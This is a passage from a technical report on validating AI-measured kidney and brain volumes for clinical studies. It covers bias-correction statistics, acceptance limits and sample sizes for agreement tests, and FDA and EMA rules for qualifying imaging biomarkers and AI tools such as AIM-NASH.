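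With large samples, the intervals from prediction-powered inference contain the true value as often as they should even when the model is poor, though a poor model makes them wider. In the original version of the method, they can become wider than intervals from the expert data alone. Newer versions prevent this in large samples by weighting the model's volumes according to how useful they are.

The kidney study gives an example. Suppose that a specialist measures the growth of 60 patients, the model measures the other 240, and the specialist's growth figures have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of average growth, in percentage points, for two models whose random errors are independent of the specialist's figure:

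| Standard deviation of the difference between model and specialist | 60 specialist measurements alone | Original method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 5 points | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

With the noisier model, the original method is worse than ignoring the model altogether. With the best weight, even that model is useful.

Gronsbell and colleagues favour a method that the statisticians Chen and Chen published in 2000, long before the current debate. It starts from the expert result and adjusts it:

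corrected result = expert result in subset − w × (model result in subset − model result in all scans)

The bracket measures how unusual the subset is. For example, if the 50 patients in the hippocampus subset have slightly large hippocampi, their volumes might average 2.55 mL when measured by experts and 2.73 mL when measured by the model, compared with a model average of 2.70 mL for all patients. A weight of 1 gives a corrected average of 2.52 mL. The best weight here is about 1.44, because the model understates real differences. It gives a corrected average of 2.51 mL and lowers the standard error from 0.030 to 0.024 mL. Some versions of prediction-powered inference only allow weights between 0 and 1 and would miss this gain.

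In large samples, the Chen and Chen method is never less precise than using the expert data alone. Gronsbell and colleagues tested it on 5,397 South Asian participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, of whom only 288 had a scan measuring abdominal fat. They trained one strong and one weak model on white British participants to predict the missing values, then estimated how fat mass varies with age, sex and body mass index. With the weak model, the original prediction-powered method gave standard errors at least 35% larger than the 288 scans alone did, while the Chen and Chen method reduced the standard error by 22% for body mass index and 7% for sex. With the strong model, all the corrections were more precise than using the scans alone.

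The method has to estimate a table of weights when a regression has several predictors, and these weights can be unstable if the subset is small. Gronsbell and colleagues suggest that a single weight may work better in that case. A simple comparison of average volumes needs only one weight per group.

Much of this methodology is older than the names suggest. Song and colleagues point out that the original formula matches the "difference estimator" from survey sampling, and that the weighted version is close to another standard survey method. Recent work mainly extends these ideas to regressions and complicated machine learning models. The disagreement is now largely about precision, since all the methods that make few assumptions fail when the subset is unrepresentative in a way that nobody can model.

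### Volumes used as predictors

Older methods of correcting for measurement error are still useful when the volume is a predictor. The simplest divides the estimated effect by the reliability fraction from the attenuation formula. A study can estimate this fraction from repeat scans. In the kidney example, 0.21 / 0.47 recovers the true effect of 0.45 mL/min. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the correction removes the bias but does not restore the lost statistical power.

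Regression calibration replaces each model volume with the expert volume that it most likely corresponds to. The group fits an equation for this in the reference subset, with diagnosis and the study's other variables included. In the hippocampus example, the equation for patients is roughly

expected volume = 2.5 + 1.5 × (model volume − 2.7)

A patient with a model volume of 3.0 mL would get a replacement value of 2.95 mL. The main regression then uses these replacement values, and the group repeats both steps on resampled data so that the standard error includes the uncertainty from estimating them.

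In SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation), the researcher adds extra random error to the measured growth, records how the estimated effect shrinks, and extends the trend back to zero error. In the kidney example, the estimate is 0.21 with the existing error variance of 18, 0.14 with a variance of 36, and 0.10 with 54. The result depends on which curve the researcher extends. The correct curve gives 0.45, but a quadratic through the same three points gives 0.32.

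In their usual forms, all three methods assume that the error is unrelated to the patient's outcome once the true volume is known. This assumption would be false if the patients who lose kidney function fastest also have the large cysts that a model tends to leave out. Repeat scans cannot reveal this problem, because the model may leave out the same cyst both times.

Predict-then-debias, a 2025 method that both Song and colleagues and Gronsbell and colleagues discuss, avoids the assumption by applying the Chen and Chen formula to the regression itself. The group runs the regression three times, using expert growth in the subset, model growth in the subset, and model growth in all patients. If these give effects of 0.47, 0.23 and 0.21, the estimate with a weight of 1 is 0.47 − (0.23 − 0.21) = 0.45. Putting model volumes into the formula for ordinary prediction-powered inference is riskier,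 because that formula was designed for errors in the outcome.

Even this method recovers only the effect that the expert's volumes would have shown. If the expert's own random error were 2% per scan, the attenuation fraction for growth would be 16/(16 + 8), or 0.67, and the corrected effect would still be a third too small. The group would need repeat expert measurements to correct the remaining bias.

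### Applying this to promptable segmentation

Nobody appears to have published an analysis that applies prediction-powered inference to volumes from a promptable model. The closest examples are the melanoma images and the abdominal fat scans, and neither involved a mask. The method needs only pairs of numbers, so it could be applied to these volumes too. However, changing the reader, prompting rules or software version during the study could change the errors, so the random sample has to cover the whole period and every reader.

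Standard formulas also assume that cases are independent, and Chen and colleagues leave clustered and repeated data to future work. A patient's two kidneys are not independent, and neither are scans of one patient from two visits. The kidney group should therefore sample patients, add the volumes of both kidneys, and analyse one growth figure per patient.

The group can reuse the specialists' outlines of 100 enrolment scans, planned for the agreement test, if it picks the patients at random within each Mayo class and weights them by class. Analysing growth also requires expert volumes at follow-up. Outlining the second scan for 60 of those patients, again chosen at random, would add 120 kidneys and take one specialist 30 to 90 hours. The group should also finalise its analysis plan before anyone compares the model's volumes with the specialists'.

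Song and colleagues advise researchers to publish the corrected estimate next to the one from expert data alone. If the two differ by much more than their standard errors allow, the sampling may have gone wrong. They also warn that a narrower interval does not prove the model is accurate. In the hippocampus example, the model's volumes understated the difference between patients and controls by two-fifths, yet using them halved the standard error.

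## Deciding when the evidence is enough

Krainak and Delfino (2015), in *Baseline Total Kidney Volume (TKV) as a prognostic biomarker*, advised their FDA colleagues that the acceptable uncertainty in a kidney volume depends on how the study uses it. Counting voxels on MRI or CT tends to give average errors below 1%. Ultrasound with the ellipsoid formula is much less accurate. For kidneys under 500 mL, its limits of agreement with CT were −120 and +138 mL, which can be more than a quarter of the kidney's volume.

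The FDA still accepts ultrasound volumes, along with MRI and CT volumes, for choosing trial participants. Enrolling a few unsuitable patients makes a trial somewhat less efficient, but a doctor who relied on the same ultrasound volume could easily put a patient in the wrong Mayo class. A group should therefore decide how it will use the volumes before asking whether they are good enough.

### Setting the acceptance limit

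An acceptance limit is the largest error a group will tolerate for a given use. It should follow from the smallest difference that matters for that use. The limits below are for the invented kidney study.

| Use of the volume | Error that matters most | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing average volume in two groups of patients | Difference in bias between the groups | 2 percentage points |
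| Comparing average growth in two arms of a trial | Random error from scan to scan | Within-patient standard deviation of 2% |
| Choosing treatment for one patient | Total error on that patient's scan | Limits of agreement within ±10% |

For the group comparison, suppose the smallest difference of interest is 10% in average volume. If measurement error may account for at most a fifth of that difference, the two groups' biases can differ by up to 2 percentage points. A bias that both groups share matters much less.

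In the trial example, true yearly growth has a variance of 16. An error of 2% on each scan adds 2 × 2² = 8, so the trial needs 1.5 times as many patients as it would with perfect measurements. A sponsor might accept that increase and set 2% as the limit. Hand outlines of one MRI sequence in the study by Dev and colleagues would be well over this limit, at 5.2%, while the average of five corrected model masks, leaving out the most extreme, would be just under it, at 1.9%.

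For one patient, the limit depends on how an error in volume affects the Mayo class. The implied growth rate is

growth rate = (volume / (150 × height))^(1/age) − 1

with the volume in mL and the height in metres. Near the boundary between classes 1B and 1C, a volume that is 10% too high raises this rate by about 0.2 percentage points in a 46-year-old, but by about 0.5 points in a 20-year-old. Each class is 1.5 points wide. If patients are spread evenly across the classes, limits of ±10% would put about 6% of 46-year-olds in the wrong class, and about 14% of 20-year-olds. To get the younger group down to 6%, the limits would have to be about ±4%.

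Doctors consider tolvaptan from class 1C upwards, so only errors that move a patient across the boundary between 1B and 1C change the treatment advice. The group could keep the ±10% limit for most patients and have a specialist outline the kidneys of anyone close to that boundary.

### How many scans the test needs

A test on a few scans can produce narrow limits of agreement by luck. To guard against this, the group can require that the 95% confidence interval around each limit also lies inside the acceptance limit. If the model has no bias and the differences follow a normal distribution, the number of expert-measured scans needed for about an 80% chance of passing is roughly

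n = (5.54 × s / (L − 1.96 × s))²

Here s is the standard deviation of the percentage differences between model and expert, and L is the acceptance limit. The bottom of the fraction is the room between the true limits of agreement and the acceptance limit. The 5.54 combines the uncertainty of an estimated limit (about 1.71 × s / √n) with the confidence level and the chance of passing. With L at 10%, the formula gives these numbers:

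| Standard deviation of the differences | True limits of agreement | Scans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | ±6.9% | about 40 |
| 4.0% | ±7.8% | about 105 |
| 4.24% | ±8.3% | about 195 |
| 4.5% | ±8.8% | about 450 |
| 5.0% | ±9.8% | about 19,000 |

A model whose true limits are just inside the acceptance limit is almost impossible to validate this way, because even a tiny sampling error could put the estimated limits outside it.

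The third row matches the earlier example in which the model and each specialist make independent errors of 3%. The 100 scans planned for the kidney study would then have slightly less than a 50% chance of passing. But two specialists will outline those scans, and if their errors are independent, averaging their volumes halves the variance of the reference error. The standard deviation of the differences then falls to 3.67%, about 53 scans are enough, and 100 would pass more than 95% of the time.

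A small model bias uses up much of the allowed error. With the averaged reference and 100 scans, a bias of 1% would lower the chance of passing to about 80%, and a bias of 2% would lower it to about 25%.

The group should set a separate limit for gross failures, since a few very bad masks break the assumption of a normal distribution. If it wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of masks are badly wrong, it needs 59 scans with no such mask, or 93 with only one.

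Showing that the bias is similar in two groups takes more scans. To have the same chance of confirming that the bias differs by less than 2 points between early and late disease, the kidney study would need about 71 expert-measured scans in each group, again with two specialists. If that is too many, the researchers can estimate the difference from a reference subset and correct for it. They cannot correct a single patient's measurement this way, because its error is unknown.

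### The validation study in order

1. **Write down the use and the acceptance limits.** If the volumes have several uses, each needs its own limit. The group should also decide what it will do if the model passes for one use and fails for another. A model that meets the limit for trials but not for individuals could still serve the research.
2. **Fix the whole method.** This covers the model version, the prompting rules, the number of corrections, the cut-off and every clean-up step. Any tuning has to happen on other scans.
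3. **Collect unseen scans from the places where the model will be used.** For the kidney study, this means every scanner in the hospital group. If other hospitals will rely on the results, their scans belong in the test too. The 100 test scans could include twenty from each Mayo class, with enough men, women and younger patients to show a large difference in error between them.
4. **Use at least two expert readers who work separately.** A third can settle large disagreements, such as whether a cyst belongs to the kidney or the liver. The group should keep the original outlines, because they show how far experts differ.
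5. **Add repeat scans.** The 35 patients who return for a second MRI provide the within-patient error, which the comparison with experts cannot.
6. **Write the analysis plan before anyone sees the results.** It should include the formulas, the handling of empty masks, the definition of a gross failure, and the subgroups. Otherwise, the group could drop three awkward scans and call them poor quality after finding that they widened the limits.
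7. **Run the test once and report every scan.** A group that changes the method after a failure needs new test scans, because the old ones have now helped to shape it.
8. **Test again after any change.** The group can start by replaying the saved prompts through the new version. If the volumes differ between versions with a standard deviation of 1%, 100 scans would show an average shift to within about 0.2 points. A shift that matters, or a new scanner, calls for new expert measurements.

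### What the FDA asks of a measuring tool

The order above largely follows the steps in FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), which is nonbinding guidance for companies that want to sell imaging software or scanners in the US. The FDA still listed it as final in August 2026. The FDA recommends that companies define the quantity, choose a reference standard, and set acceptance criteria from the intended use before collecting data. Its example is a tool for measuring lesions on MRI, with a bias below 10% for lesions of 3 to 20 mm. The company could test this on phantoms, which are objects of known size made for scanning. Phantoms provide a true size to compare against, which an expert's outline cannot, but they are simpler than patients.

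The FDA advises more testing for software that is more automated. It reasons that someone who reviews and corrects each result will probably catch gross errors but may miss modest errors and small biases. A promptable model used by a trained reader is semi-automated, and its maker should test both the automatic result and the final measurement after the user's edits. If an AI agent or a fixed phrase supplies the prompt and nobody checks the mask, the system would presumably count as fully automated. For such systems, the FDA expects test scans that include difficult cases and a range of scanners, and a description of errors that users might not notice.

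The FDA also prefers software to show a measurement's uncertainty on the screen, in the same units as the measurement. A display of "1,062 mL, probably between 956 and 1,168" would be much more useful to a doctor than a Dice score in the manual. This guidance does not cover clinical validation, such as whether the volume predicts kidney failure.

Some of the FDA's terms, including bias, linearity and repeatability, come from the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), which the Radiological Society of North America founded in 2007. QIBA's panels of clinicians, physicists, statisticians and manufacturers wrote "profiles" for particular biomarkers. A profile makes a claim about how precise the measurement is and lists the scanning, reading and software requirements for the claim to hold. A typical claim gives the measured change above which one can be 95% confident that the patient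 has really changed.

If the kidney group's within-patient error is 2%, it could claim in this form that a measured change above 5.5% is probably real, provided that the scanner, sequence, reader and model version stay the same. The claim also requires a slope close to 1 between measured and true volume. If the model underestimates growth, a patient's true volume can change by more than 5.5% without the measured change crossing the threshold.

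### What the qualification of kidney volume covers

A drug company normally has to persuade regulators that a biomarker suits the purpose before using it in a trial. Qualification settles this once for a stated use, called the context of use, so the company can then rely on the biomarker for that use without the FDA reconsidering it each time.

The Polycystic Kidney Disease Outcomes Consortium, led by the non-profit Critical Path Institute, began working with the FDA on kidney volume in 2010. It pooled three patient registries and two long-term studies, with kidney images from 2,355 people. In the FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Review for Total Kidney Volume*, the agency's statisticians limited their analysis to 925 patients who resembled likely trial participants. Of these, 300 had a confirmed 30% decline in filtering capacity. Adding kidney volume to age and filtering capacity improved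 predictions of this decline, but the improvement looked modest when the statisticians tested each model on patients it had not been fitted to (cross-validation).

The reviewers also estimated the effect on a trial in patients aged 20 to 50 with fairly good kidney function. Without selecting by kidney volume, the trial would have to enrol about 11 untreated patients, and screen 13, to see one such decline within three years. Admitting only patients with a kidney volume above 1 litre would reduce the number to enrol to 9 but raise the number to screen to about 25. Selecting the half of patients with the highest combined risk score worked better than this cutoff. Adding volume to that score reduced the number to enrol from 8.6 to 7.8 and the number to screen from 17.2 to 15.6.

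The FDA's final guidance, published in September 2016, covers a single measurement of total kidney volume at the start of a trial, used to choose patients aged 12 or over who are at high risk of losing kidney function. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had already accepted a similar use in *Total Kidney Volume (TKV) as a prognostic biomarker* (2015). The EMA did not endorse a particular cut-off for volume or age, and it asked for confirmation in independent data. It also warned that restricting a trial to high-risk patients may slow recruitment, which could use up some of the time saved.

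Neither decision covers kidney growth. The consortium left growth out of its application because it had found that growth did not improve predictions beyond baseline volume and age. For a trial that uses growth as its outcome, the relevant decision is the FDA's separate 2018 designation of kidney volume as a "reasonably likely" surrogate endpoint.

The decisions also don't approve any software. About half the patients in the database had their baseline volume from MRI, a quarter from CT and a quarter from ultrasound. The measurements used either stereology, which counts the grid points that fall on the kidney, or the ellipsoid formula. According to the FDA, how well a method has to measure volume depends on the statistical model the trial uses to select patients. A company that used nnInteractive would start with an accepted biomarker but would still have to show that its own volumes were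 precise enough.

The experts are hard to match in that comparison. Krainak and Delfino cite differences between readers of roughly 1% to 1.6% on CT and MRI, about half the 3% error assumed for each specialist in the invented study. Those figures exclude the variation from rescanning a patient.

### AIM-NASH: the qualification of a tool

Regulators have qualified a particular AI program, PathAI's AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies in trials for MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. The EMA's committee accepted it in February 2025. The FDA (2025) followed in December and called it the first AI drug development tool to qualify. PathAI (2025) now calls the program AIM-MASH AI Assist.

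AIM-NASH scores each biopsy separately for fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells and scarring. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) defines a narrow context of use. The software assists one central pathologist, who accepts or rejects each score, and it works only with slides scanned on the Aperio AT2. A trial can use the scores both to enrol patients and to judge the result.

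PathAI trained the models on more than 6,000 images of each of two stains, with 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. It then tested them on slides from trials of other drugs, checked the results against criteria set in advance, and locked the models before validation. Two pathologists scored each biopsy to set the reference, and a third settled disagreements. AIM-NASH's agreement with this reference was no worse than that of individual pathologists for fat and scarring, within a margin fixed in advance, and better for inflammation and swollen cells.

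This test used a relative standard, agreement as good as an individual expert's, whereas the ±10% limit for kidneys is absolute. A relative standard makes sense when trials already rely on experts and no better reference exists, but it is easier to meet where experts do badly. Pathologists agree only poorly to moderately on inflammation and swollen cells, the two features on which AIM-NASH beat them. For kidney volume, a model could be as good as a specialist and still be too imprecise to measure one year's growth, so the kidney group should use both standards.

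The pathologist's review is also a limited safeguard. Under the proposed workflow, the pathologist accepts a score within one point of their own, and a difference of two points goes to a second pathologist. Trials commonly count an improvement of one stage in scarring as a success, so a difference that the pathologist is supposed to accept can decide a patient's result. The EMA advises companies to check whether the drug's effect differs between slides scored mainly by the software and rejected slides scored by people. A kidney trial could make the same comparison between masks that a specialist had to redraw and those that they did not.

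The qualification applies only to the locked version. The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so drug companies have to document even minor changes to the tool in their applications for approval, and a major change may require a new qualification. All the validation data came from the US, and the EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in later validation. The FDA and the EMA have accepted an AI measurement with a fixed version, a named scanner and a human reviewer. A promptable model's output also depends on the prompt, so a company seeking the same status for one would probably have to fix the prompting rules as well.

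### Drug decisions, software updates and European law

If an AI method has not been qualified, regulators judge the evidence it supplies about a drug case by case. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to do this, but it was still a draft in July 2026. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) summarises the proposal as seven steps that begin by defining the question the model should answer and its context of use. The evidence required depends on the risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

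For example, a kidney volume has limited influence if it is one of several entry criteria and a specialist has checked the mask. An unchecked volume has much more influence if it determines whether a drug slowed kidney growth, and an error could lead to the approval of a drug that doesn't work. The two uses would need different amounts of evidence even with identical software. The FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles on 14 January 2026. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that they call for attention to risk over a product's whole life, including after the first validation.

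Companies that sell AI devices in the US can ask the FDA to accept planned updates in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025 version), the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original application, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), though other changes may still need one. A maker of kidney software could, for instance, plan to retrain its model on scans from new MRI machines and commit to releasing the update only if the limits of agreement stay within ±10% on a fixed set of test scans.

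European law treats the drug trial and the medical product separately. The EMA notes that its qualification opinions don't replace the requirements of other laws, including the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs a CE mark, usually after a review by an independent body. The AI Act adds duties for AI in such products, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The version adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so the date may have changed.

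The kidney group can use a research model to study its 300 patients under ordinary research rules. Once a doctor uses a volume to decide whether to offer tolvaptan, the software has a medical purpose and the device rules apply. EU hospitals may make and use their own devices under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. A hospital that buys a CE-marked or FDA-cleared product instead should read its stated intended use. Clearance for drawing outlines that a radiotherapy planner will edit is not evidence that the software can measure 5% growth in a kidney.
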